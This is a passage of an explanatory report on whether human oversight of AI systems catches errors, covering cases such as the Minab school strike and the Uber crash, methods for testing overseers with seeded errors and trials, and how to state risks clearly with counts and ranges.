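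Unlike Robodebt's critics, the driver had full power to intervene, but she didn't sustain her attention. An alert would have had to come seconds earlier to bring her attention back in time, but the software couldn't warn her about a danger it hadn't recognised.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. At least 123 children died, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). A UN mission counted 157 deaths in total.

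US forces were using the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform from the company Palantir that helps to find and select targets. Press reports describe several failures:

- Outdated intelligence. The site had changed, but the military's record of it had not been properly updated, according to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.
- Ignored warnings, which press reports citing US officials also blame.
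- Over-reliance on AI for checks that had previously taken human analysts hours.
- Cuts to the staff responsible for preventing civilian harm, as IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports.

Much of this comes from Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review, and Bloomberg's sources were officials involved in the review. Several articles repeat the account without independently confirming it.

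Officials have confirmed far less in public. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN, an investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. Members of Congress demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had not released it by 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote.

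There is therefore no published official finding on who approved the target, what that person saw, or how much Maven influenced the decision. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but his belief isn't evidence from the investigation. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

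Palantir's reply and the press reports could both be largely true. Software can work as designed and still recommend a school as a target if its records describe the building as a military site. A person who checks the recommendation against the same records will find no discrepancy. To catch the error, the overseer would need recent images or another independent source, and enough time to examine them.

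People using Maven may have had little time to oversee it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped the US and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average isn't the time anyone spent on each decision, because many people would have worked on the targets at once and planners may have chosen some long before. But former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

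### What case reports cannot show

The public is much more likely to hear about an overseer's failure than a success. If an analyst rejects a wrongly chosen target, or a safety driver brakes in time, there may be no victim, court case or inquiry, and often no record that the system was wrong.

Case reports can't tell us what share of errors overseers catch. Suppose one in 50 missed errors becomes public. In one organisation, a system makes 1,000 errors and overseers catch 900. In another, a system makes 200 errors and overseers catch 100. Each organisation misses 100 errors, two of which become public. Overseers caught 90% of errors in the first organisation and 50% in the second, but a newspaper reader would see two failures at each.

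Many failures also stay hidden. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that technical faults like Allegheny County's are not uncommon, but that organisations rarely disclose them. Public cases therefore overrepresent sudden harm that is hard to conceal, such as a strike on a school, while small errors that affect many people may never become known.

Inquiries can still show how a failure happened and which safeguards were missing. To measure how often oversight works, researchers need records of ordinary decisions as well as disasters, which the hotline and bail studies had. The table compares the cases, but its counts of successes and failures can't be used to estimate how common each is.

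| Case | Overseer | What they knew and saw | What they could stop | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County hotline | Trained call screeners | The call, family records and a score, but not the data behind the score | An investigation, with a supervisor's approval if the label was mandatory | They rejected 43% of wrong mandatory labels and often corrected scores that were too low |
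| MASAI breast screening | One or two radiologists | The mammogram and the software's findings | A wrong result for one woman | Screening found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading |
| Bail in a mid-Atlantic city | 62 judges | Scores, a recommendation and details the algorithm ignored | Any release or detention recommendation | 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better |
| Robodebt | In effect, benefit recipients; later, tribunal members | Recipients knew their work history but often not how the calculation worked | One person's debt, but not the scheme | The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion |
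| Uber test car | One safety driver | The road, when she looked at it; an alert 0.2 seconds before impact | The car, at any time | She was looking at her phone, and a pedestrian died |
| Minab school strike | Not officially disclosed | Reportedly, outdated intelligence | Not officially disclosed | At least 123 children reportedly died; the Pentagon has not published its findings |

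## How can an organisation test whether its oversight works?

An organisation has to test its own overseers to find out how many errors they catch, because public cases can't show this and the records it already keeps rarely do.

### Why ordinary records prove little

If a hiring manager rejects 2% of the software's scores, the software may be excellent, or she may be approving bad scores without checking them. Most of the evidence organisations offer that their oversight works is ambiguous in the same way.

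| Evidence | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few overrides | The system is nearly always right | The overseer rarely looks |
| Many overrides | She catches many errors | She rejects many correct outputs |
| A signature on every decision | She examined every case | She signed without reading |
| Fast reviews | The cases were easy | She skipped the evidence |
| No complaints | The system harmed nobody | Affected people didn't know what had gone wrong |

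Two overseers can have the same override rate but leave very different numbers of errors. If a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs and each overseer overrides 50 outputs, both have an override rate of 5%. But one might override all the wrong outputs and leave no errors, while the other overrides 50 correct outputs and leaves 100 errors. Similarly, in Angelova and colleagues' bail study, the better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often.

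AESIA recommends logging both what the system proposed and what the person decided. A deployer can then have a specialist judge a random sample of cases again without seeing either answer. The sample must include outputs that the overseer accepted, because any missed errors will be among them.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, similarly describes good practice in a June 2026 consultation report as tracking overrides, looking for patterns in them, and using the results to improve both the AI system and its oversight. It also suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions and having people who did not build a system monitor it after launch.

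### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that a tester places among real outputs. For the hiring software, a test could work like this:

1. Specialists agree on the right scores for a set of past interviews.
2. The tester spoils some of these in ways the system really fails, for example by garbling a transcript and lowering the score to match.
3. The tester mixes them with correct outputs and doesn't mark which is which.
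4. The manager reviews them all, and the tester records whether she rejects each score and what she decides instead.
5. The tester calculates her catch rate and her false override rate.
6. The manager sees her results, including the errors she missed.

The fourth step covers her final decision because noticing a fault and correcting it are different skills. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) describes an experiment in which a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people recognise the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback on their past decisions improved both recognition and decisions, which is a good reason to include the sixth step.

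Suppose the manager catches 45 of 50 seeded errors. Her estimated catch rate is 90%, but she may have been lucky or unlucky in the errors she happened to get. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's formula for proportions, runs from about 79% to 96%. More seeded errors would give a more precise estimate:

| Errors caught | Estimated catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
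| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |

If a reviewer catches 45 of 50 errors in a test, an employer that requires a catch rate of at least 80% can't be confident that she meets it, because the confidence interval extends below 80%. The interval also accounts only for chance. If all 50 errors were garbled transcripts, the test wouldn't show whether she notices a missed qualification.

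A test of oversight must include correct outputs as well as errors, because a reviewer who catches 90% of errors can still do more harm than good if she overrides too many correct outputs.

Realistic tests take a lot of time. At an error rate of 1%, the manager would have to review 5,000 outputs to encounter 50 errors, which would take 25 days at 200 a day. Testers therefore tend to plant errors much more densely, which makes the errors easier to catch because the overseer has more reason to be suspicious.

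### Why people do better when they expect a test

Someone who knows she is being tested will probably read more carefully than usual, and a short test may end before she gets tired. Suppose the manager catches 90% of errors when she reads carefully, but on an ordinary afternoon she reads only two-thirds of the cases carefully and accepts the rest unread. She would catch 60% of the errors that afternoon, so the test would have overstated her catch rate by 30 percentage points.

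The fall can be much larger. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, the rejection rate after 50 or more permission requests was less than a third of the rate early in a session. A test that stopped after ten requests would have missed this. Gaube and colleagues also point out that people are bad at long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting outputs quickly. Organisations usually suspend those targets for the hour or two of an announced test.

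Unannounced errors in live work would give a more realistic result, but AESIA would limit planted errors to test environments because they could cause real mistakes. Software on some airport X-ray machines reduces that risk by inserting a picture of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag, then notifying the screener that it was a test. An employer could similarly add invented applicants to the queue, since nobody would lose a job if the manager missed the error. This would be harder to justify in a hospital, where an invented urgent scan could delay a real patient's treatment.

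Secret tests can also damage trust. Overseers may feel spied on, or they may dismiss a real fault as another test. A reasonable compromise is to tell them that unannounced tests will happen, but not when, and to agree in advance on what managers may do with the results.

### Comparing the AI, the person and both together

Seeded errors measure how well someone spots particular mistakes, but the organisation also needs to know whether oversight improves its decisions overall. Walter's minimum test compares the results of oversight with what would have happened if nobody had intervened. A comparison with people who work without the AI would also be useful.

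Suppose a hospital has 1,000 past head scans with confirmed diagnoses. It records the software's answers and has some radiologists read the scans without the software and others with it.

| Who decided | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 920 | 80 |
| Radiologists alone | 850 | 150 |
| Radiologists with AI | 900 | 100 |

Accepting every AI output would have left only 80 errors, fewer than the radiologists made with the AI's help. If the hospital compared only the last two rows, it would miss this and conclude that the arrangement works well, because the AI helps radiologists avoid 50 errors. The hospital could use the logs to find the reason. If the radiologists corrected 40 of the AI's 80 errors but reversed 60 of its correct answers, reducing false overrides would help most. The hospital should also check how serious the errors were before concluding that oversight does harm, since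 catching 40 missed bleeds may matter more than causing 60 unnecessary reviews.

This comparison is expensive because specialists must read every scan twice. Using past cases avoids any risk to current patients, but it leaves out the time pressure and the chance to examine the patient. Withholding the AI from some current patients would be more realistic, but it could harm them if the AI is useful.

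In hiring, where the right answer is often unknown, a panel of experts can supply a reference answer, though its members may have the same prejudices as the overseer. The organisation should also repeat the comparison for different groups of applicants, because decisions can be good on average but worse for some groups.

### Assigning cases by chance

Suppose a company introduces a new review procedure in March and finds fewer errors in April. The procedure may have helped, but the provider may also have updated the model, or the applicants may have had better microphones. Randomly assigning cases to the old or new procedure deals with this problem by making the two groups similar on average. In The Parliament Magazine, Walter argued that the AI Act should require randomised trials of oversight as part of conformity assessment, the process by which a provider shows that a high-risk system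 meets the Act's requirements.

A deployer can run its own trial. For some applicants, managers might see the score before judging the recorded interview, and for others they might judge the interview first. Before starting, the deployer should choose a measure of success, such as the share of decisions that an independent panel considers wrong. A computer then assigns each applicant to one of the two procedures at random, as in the MASAI trial of breast screening. The panel judges the decisions without knowing which procedure produced them.

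Managers who use both procedures may carry habits from one to the other. The company can avoid this by randomly assigning each week or each manager to one procedure, but it will then need more cases.

Getting enough cases is usually the main obstacle. A trial would need about 6,700 cases under each procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 4%. Few small employers interview that many people, so it would make more sense for a provider to run one trial across many customers.

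A trial is easiest to defend ethically when nobody knows which procedure is better and both meet a reasonable minimum standard. Removing a check known to prevent serious harm would not be acceptable. Once the AI Act's oversight duties apply, using a high-risk system without any oversight for one group of applicants would probably also be illegal. The deployer can still estimate what the AI would have done alone by logging its outputs without acting on them.

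### A template for documenting oversight

Before an organisation can test its oversight, it has to decide what the oversight is meant to achieve. Gaube and colleagues' documentation template provides a structure for this. It has three parts:

- The task: its goals and risks, the AI system and its known failures, the people who use it, and the rules they work under.
- The oversight: what it should prevent, the tools available, the overseers' skills and authority, and how they report problems.
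- The process: what overseers monitor and how often, how they assess risks, how they decide, and how they can intervene.

Organisations complete the second and third parts of the template separately for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. They start by identifying the levels they are responsible for, and can skip items that don't apply. The template is meant for regulators and auditors as well as developers and deployers.

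The completed hiring example is useful but incomplete. It describes a tool that warns the manager about poor audio and transcription errors, and a manager who may miss problems because she has many applicants and little time. It omits measurable results, such as lower error rates, which the template suggests including for the oversight task. It also leaves overseers to decide when to intervene, without a threshold such as a maximum share of wrongly transcribed words.

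A company could complete the template and still not know whether its manager catches any errors. Adding the latest test results, with their date and the version of the AI system, would make the document much more informative. An auditor could then see whether anyone had repeated the test since the system was last updated.

### Standards and data-protection guidance

The planned European standard EN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. AESIA's guide listed it as in development in December 2025. DIN published a draft within the same framework in August 2026, which may still change in response to public comments.

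A finished standard could give providers some legal certainty. If the EU cites it in its Official Journal, a system that follows it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers. But this presumption applies to how the provider designs the system, so it wouldn't show that a particular hospital has appointed competent overseers, as Article 26 requires.

Data-protection guidance is older and deals with the narrower question of whether a person was really involved in a decision. The 2018 European guidelines don't count a token human review as involvement, and they advise organisations to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage. They don't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An organisation could use results from seeded errors as evidence that its reviewers do more than sign off decisions, but those results would be personal data about the reviewers.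 The organisation would need a lawful basis for collecting them and should tell staff what it records and why.

### Should organisations have to prove that oversight works?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks public agencies should have to test whether human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. In the 2022 journal version of *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green examined 41 policies and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, a promise of human oversight makes a flawed system seem acceptable and gives agencies and vendors someone else to blame.

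Judges in Indiana and Wisconsin can disagree with a risk score, but that freedom protects defendants only if judges use it well. Green proposes that an agency should first justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan through a democratic process.

Walter overstates Green's position by citing Green as someone who would abandon human oversight altogether. Green would allow oversight where an agency can support it with evidence. Walter agrees with Green that oversight often fails, and cites research in which British police assumed that a facial recognition system was right three times as often as it was. But Walter regards the Allegheny County hotline as evidence that people can correct many errors in some settings, and concludes that each high-risk use needs its own test.

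Walter made this proposal while the AI Act was still a draft, and the final Act does not require such tests. Conformity assessment takes place before a system goes on sale. A provider could show that its own volunteers can catch errors, but this would be weak evidence that a busy recruiter at another company would catch them. A legal requirement would work better if the provider had to show that competent people can detect the system's errors, and each deployer had to check that its own overseers actually detect them.

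It is also unclear what should happen after a failed test. In the policy brief, Walter says the law should limit or prohibit human oversight that doesn't prevent harm or makes it worse. But in *The Parliament Magazine*, Walter says nobody should use a system in its current form if oversight can't prevent its biases. Removing the overseer makes sense if the AI is safe enough alone and the overseer mainly adds errors. If the AI is too unreliable to work alone and the overseer can't correct it, the organisation should stop using it or limit it to cases where it performs well.

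Financial regulators have raised a different objection, about the amount of AI output. Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, reported in February that industry participants had told the Bank of England that traditional controls were under strain as generative AI and agents moved into core processes. Firms have an interest in saying so, because human review is expensive. But by May, according to Alexander (2026) in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, officials from the Bank of England and the FSB considered human checks on individual outputs inadequate for the risks of generative AI. They thought it more important for firms to make someone accountable for the whole process.

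The FSB's June report still lists human approval of every decision as one option, suited to cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as health insurance claims. It also lists ways for customers to appeal, and "kill switches" that can stop a system or gradually return its work to people. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported that the FSB called on firms in October to decide, according to risk, when an agent has to stop and ask a person. This would reserve people's attention for the actions that most need it, if firms identify those actions correctly.

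Organisations also have good reasons to keep human oversight even when overseers perform imperfectly. Someone who catches half of a system's dangerous errors may prevent a lot of harm if her false overrides are easy to correct. People can also notice failures that no tester thought of, like the maintainer who rejected the malicious code from AISI's test. And someone refused a loan needs a person who can listen to new facts and change the decision, however accurate the system is on average.

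These reasons support giving people real power over a system, but they don't justify claiming that those people make it safe. Green's demand for evidence is most persuasive when an organisation relies on that claim. If an employer justifies using the interview software by saying a manager will catch the garbled transcripts, it should be able to say what share she catches. If she catches only one in five, the employer could stop the software from scoring interviews with poor audio and have her assess those applicants herself.

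## How can a technical risk be stated so that listeners understand it?

An overseer who discovers that garbled transcripts are causing people to lose jobs may have to explain this to a manager who has never seen a transcript. Whether or not the law requires the report, it does little good if the manager can't tell how bad the problem is. The statement "There is a risk of transcription bias" would be true, but the manager couldn't act on it.

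### What a complete statement contains

A complete statement covers the harm, who bears it, how likely it is over what period, how sure the speaker is, and what can be done. With invented numbers, a statement about the interview software might read:

> Each month, the software gives unfairly low scores to about 20 of the 1,000 people we interview, because it garbles their answers. Most of them are not native English speakers. Our specialists checked only 500 recordings and found 10 such errors, so the true monthly number is probably between 11 and 36. If a manager scored every interview with poor audio herself, we would avoid most of these errors.

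Without the time period, the manager couldn't tell whether the figure meant 20 people a month or 20 a year. Without the range, he might take 20 for an exact count, and without the remedy he would have reason to worry but nothing to decide.

*Communicating with Patients about Harms and Risks* gives doctors a similar list: the nature of the harm, its probability, its importance to the person, and how to prevent or reduce it. The nature of a harm includes how long it lasts and whether it is reversible, and both are worth stating for AI too. For example, an employer can re-interview a wrongly rejected applicant only until it fills the post. The doctors' list doesn't mention who bears the harm, presumably because that is usually the patient. The manager who hears about the hiring software will not miss out on a job because of it, so the speaker has to say who might.

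### One fraud detector, several descriptions

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its AI system flags 90 of the fraudulent claims and 495 of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The supplier could truthfully advertise that the system has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate (495 ÷ 9,900), and that it classifies about 95% of claims correctly. But a caseworker who opens a flagged claim needs to know how often flags are right, which is about 15% of the time (90 ÷ 585). If the agency stopped payments after every flag, it would cut off 495 honest people to catch 90 dishonest ones.

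The result surprises people because 5% sounds small, but 5% of a very large group of honest claimants is far more than 90% of a small group of dishonest ones. Someone who has only the percentages can get the same answer from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

(0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

The 0.01 is the base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent, and the supplier's description leaves it out. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, 67% of flags would be correct if one claim in ten were fraudulent, but fewer than 2% would be if one in a thousand were. A supplier therefore can't say how often its flags will be correct without knowing how common fraud is among the buyer's claims.

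Medical screening has the same problem. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* describes a textbook example in which 1,030 of 10,000 women have a positive mammogram, but only 80 of those 1,030 have breast cancer.

### Do counts work better than percentages?

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage popularised counts of this kind, which they call natural frequencies. In their 1995 research, 48% of participants solved such problems correctly with counts and 22% with percentages, according to the review *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*. *Communicating study results to our patients* reports that when they tested physicians, 1 of 24 gave the right answer with probabilities and 16 of 24 with counts.

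Later studies confirmed the advantage of counts over percentages but found much lower success rates. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which an average of 4% of people succeeded with percentages and 24% with counts. To find out why three quarters failed even with counts, they asked people to write down their calculations. Many had turned the counts back into probabilities, which made the problem harder again. Weber and colleagues think school is partly to blame, because German textbooks mostly teach students to calculate with probabilities.

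These experiments asked people to work out the answer themselves. An overseer who reports a risk can instead say that about 15 of every 100 flagged claims are fraudulent, and then show the counts to explain why.

The counts also have to follow one group from start to finish. "The system flags 5 of every 100 honest claims" uses counts, but it leaves out the base rate, just as "5%" does. According to *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, natural frequencies help because they show which group is part of which.

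The wider evidence favours counts but is incomplete. Akl, Oxman and colleagues reviewed studies of health information in *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* and concluded that people probably understand counts better than percentages for diagnostic and screening tests. They rated the evidence moderate in quality, and none of the comparisons measured what people then did. Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) studied decisions about taking statins in a randomised trial, *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, and judged counts the most suitable format. The trial and the review share four authors, so they are not fully independent.

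### Relative and absolute risk

A change in risk can sound large or small depending on whether the speaker compares it with the old risk or with everyone exposed. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of a claim that mammography screening cuts the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%, which is a relative figure. In absolute terms, the same data mean that one fewer woman in 1,000 dies of it.

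People tend to see relative reductions as larger than the same reductions stated in absolute terms, and Akl and colleagues found that relative figures are probably more persuasive too. It is less clear whether they are also harder to understand. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design decision aids for patients, says that relative figures reduce understanding. But *Comparison between the standard and a new alternative format*, citing an earlier review by the same authors, reports that people understood relative and absolute reductions equally well. Even someone who understands a relative figure can get the wrong impression if nobody mentions the starting risk.

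Suppose an update to the fraud detector cuts the number of honest claims it flags from 495 to 396 per 10,000 claims. The supplier could announce 20% fewer false alarms, and it would be a real improvement for 99 honest people to escape suspicion. But the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent would rise only from 15% to 19%, so a caseworker would still have to treat a flagged person as probably honest. Relative figures can exaggerate danger as well as benefit, since a risk that doubles may have gone from one in a million to two in a million.

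A speaker can also choose whether to state the chance of harm or the chance of avoiding it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses how to present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It recommends telling officials and the public that something will go wrong 10% of the time, because saying that it won't go wrong 90% of the time may encourage them to take risks. This advice comes from behavioural economics, not from a test with AI. Giving both figures avoids steering the listener either way.

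### What does "unlikely" mean?

Using words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers can also cause misunderstanding, because people interpret them very differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research, gives each of its probability words a numerical meaning. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understood the words as the IPCC defines them.

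The 223 volunteers, 60% of them students, read 13 sentences from an IPCC report, some slightly altered. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability its writers meant, and the lowest and highest values that seemed possible. One group had no guide to the probability words, and another could consult the IPCC's key at any time. The table shows how often a reader's whole range fell within the IPCC's official range.

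| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Readers without the key | Readers with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 5% | 8% |

This standard is strict, since someone who took "very likely" to mean 85% to 99% would fail it despite being nearly right. Most readers' ranges did overlap with the official ones, but for "very unlikely", about half of the readers in both groups gave ranges entirely above 10%. Readers generally took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

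Numbers work better beside the words in the sentence than in a separate key. A later study in 24 countries and 17 languages found the same drift towards 50% and the same benefit from adding numerical ranges.

Experts disagree about these words too. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean a chance of 50% or less. One put it at 8 slopes in 100. These low figures may be reasonable, because a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche is high by a skier's standards. People who work with AI could easily call a 5% chance of a serious data leak "likely" for the same reason.

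Official scales define the same probability words differently. "Likely" covers 66–100% for the IPCC, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 60–90% for NATO, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. "Very unlikely" means under 10% for the IPCC but 5–20% on the US intelligence scale that Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) studied in *Verbal probabilities*. According to EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, research consistently criticises using such words alone. An overseer who writes that a failure is "unlikely" should add the probability she has in mind, such as "about 1 in 50 this year".

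### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experts often leave out the range around a number because they fear it will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first experiment, some participants read only a single figure, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also read a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

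Across the four experiments, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while the vague sentence reduced it by 0.55. The range barely changed trust in the people who produced the number (0.03, which could easily be due to chance), and the vague sentence reduced it a little (0.21). Participants' views on immigration did not affect how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures.

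The format used to show uncertainty affected how much people trusted the number. A range in brackets after the main estimate did not significantly reduce trust in any of the experiments, but in one experiment, both "±99,000" and a range without a central figure did. Adding only the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but it also did not make people see the number as uncertain.

The researchers then ran a fifth experiment on the live BBC News website. Some of the 1,531 readers who took part saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%". They considered the figure less certain than readers who saw it without the range, but trusted it about as much.

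A follow-up study with three of the same authors had mostly similar results. For *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Adding a range to a hospitalisation rate lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague statement significantly reduced trust in the source.

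In a second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, Kerr and colleagues found that showing a range did not significantly reduce trust in current or predicted death counts. But people who saw the range rated the numbers no more uncertain than people who didn't, even when a forecast of 591 deaths a day had a range of 371 to 1,081. Some may have kept their trust because they gave the range little attention.

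However, Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which giving a range around predicted COVID-19 deaths reduced people's general trust in scientists. In older work described in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25–49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Kerr and colleagues never found that admitting uncertainty increased trust. An overseer should give a range because it is accurate, and can expect to lose little trust by doing so, but shouldn't expect to gain any. If the range is very wide, listeners can reasonably rely less on the number.

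### What is harder with AI?

The experiments on trust used official statistics. Statisticians estimate unemployment with similar surveys year after year, so they can calculate how far off the figure is likely to be. Many AI systems have no comparable record because they are new and providers keep changing them. The range of 11 to 36 in the interview example accounts only for chance, so it could not be used to judge the software after an update the following month.

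Researchers distinguish between direct uncertainty, which concerns the number itself, and indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind it. Van der Bles, Kerr and their colleagues tested only the direct kind. With AI, the biggest doubts are often indirect. The tests may not resemble real use, or the company that ran them may have had an interest in the result. These doubts are hard to express as a range, and vague warnings did worst in the experiments. A more specific warning, such as "we tested version 3 on clear recordings, and a third of our applicants have poor audio", might do better, although the experiments did not test such warnings.

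Experts disagree about how likely the largest risks are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a survey in which roughly 40% of AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. Its own survey of AI experts found that those least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned. This doesn't settle which group is right, because learning about the subject may have made people worry, but people who already worried were also more likely to study it.

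An average hides this kind of disagreement. If half of a panel puts a risk at 1% and the other half at 30%, the average is 15.5%, which nobody on the panel believes. An official would learn more from hearing both estimates and what each side thinks the other got wrong.

### 100%, 97% or 86%?

Even when a test is sound, the speaker has to choose which of its results to report. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 AI models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models earned three very different scores:

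| Score | What counted as success |
|---|---|
| 100% | At least one right answer in several attempts at a group |
| 96% to 98% | A right answer on a single try |
| 86% on average | Right answers every time, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group |

All three scores are accurate, but they suit different decisions. The single-try score is useful to someone who asks one question and checks the answer. A company that wants a model to process forms unsupervised should care more about consistency. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that small error rates add up when a task has many steps. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰).

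The 86% figure can mislead in the other direction. A single error was enough to fail a whole group, so the figure doesn't mean that the models got 14% of their answers wrong. Kelly and colleagues also chose their starting questions from ones that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores don't measure how often a model would fail at ordinary office work. A manager needs both facts to interpret the figure.

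The choice of test can make an even bigger difference. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported in July that popular models scored below 25% on job tasks that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, drew from more than 50 industries. Someone who heard only that figure would picture AI very differently from someone who heard only "97%". Scores also go out of date within months, so a speaker should give the date and the model version as well as the task.

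### Do officials and the public understand statements about AI risk?

Several recent studies have asked people about AI risk, but they measured opinions or preferences more than understanding. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares officials' attitudes in 2022 and 2023, and notes that researchers have studied politicians and officials less than the public or AI experts. It also cites a study in which US voters considered large-scale AI risks more likely and more serious than experts did. That gap could come from differences in values, in information, or in how voters and experts read the same words.

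*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. The survey asked how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, how confident they were, and how much priority the problem deserved. The change in their answers is a good measure of persuasion but doesn't measure comprehension, because people can change their minds after misunderstanding a speaker.

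*Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) presents a visual tool that explains the risks of technologies such as facial recognition to people without technical training. The paper cites a survey of 390 AI auditing tools, only two of which communicated risks this way. The designers first asked 40 people what such a tool should do. In a later evaluation, participants preferred the atlas for its usability and appearance, and found it more helpful in deciding what they thought about facial recognition. These results are encouraging, but people's opinions of a display may be a poor guide to how well it works, as in Behzad and colleagues' experiment.

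Before sending a report on the fraud detector, the writer could easily test whether it is clear by showing the draft to a few colleagues from outside the project and asking them how many of every 100 flagged claimants are honest. The right answer is about 85. If they say 5, they have probably mistaken the false-alarm rate for the share of flags that are wrong, and the report needs rewriting.

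## Who must be told about a risk, what, and when?

The people who can act on a risk need different things from a report about it. Suppose the overseer of a hiring tool asks a panel of recruiters to re-read six months of applications. The panel judges 1,000 applicants qualified, 200 of them aged 50 or over. The tool had rejected 60 of those 200 (30%), but only 120 of the 800 younger applicants (15%). If it had rejected older applicants at the younger group's rate, about 30 more of them would have had a chance of an interview. Allowing for random variation, the number is probably between 16 and 44.

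### One finding, five messages

| Audience | Message |
|---|---|
| Engineers | From January to June, version 4.2 rejected 60 of 200 qualified applicants aged 50 or over and 120 of 800 younger ones. We don't know why, but the gap is widest among people who gave a graduation date. Please rerun the attached applications without those dates and send us the scores by Friday. |
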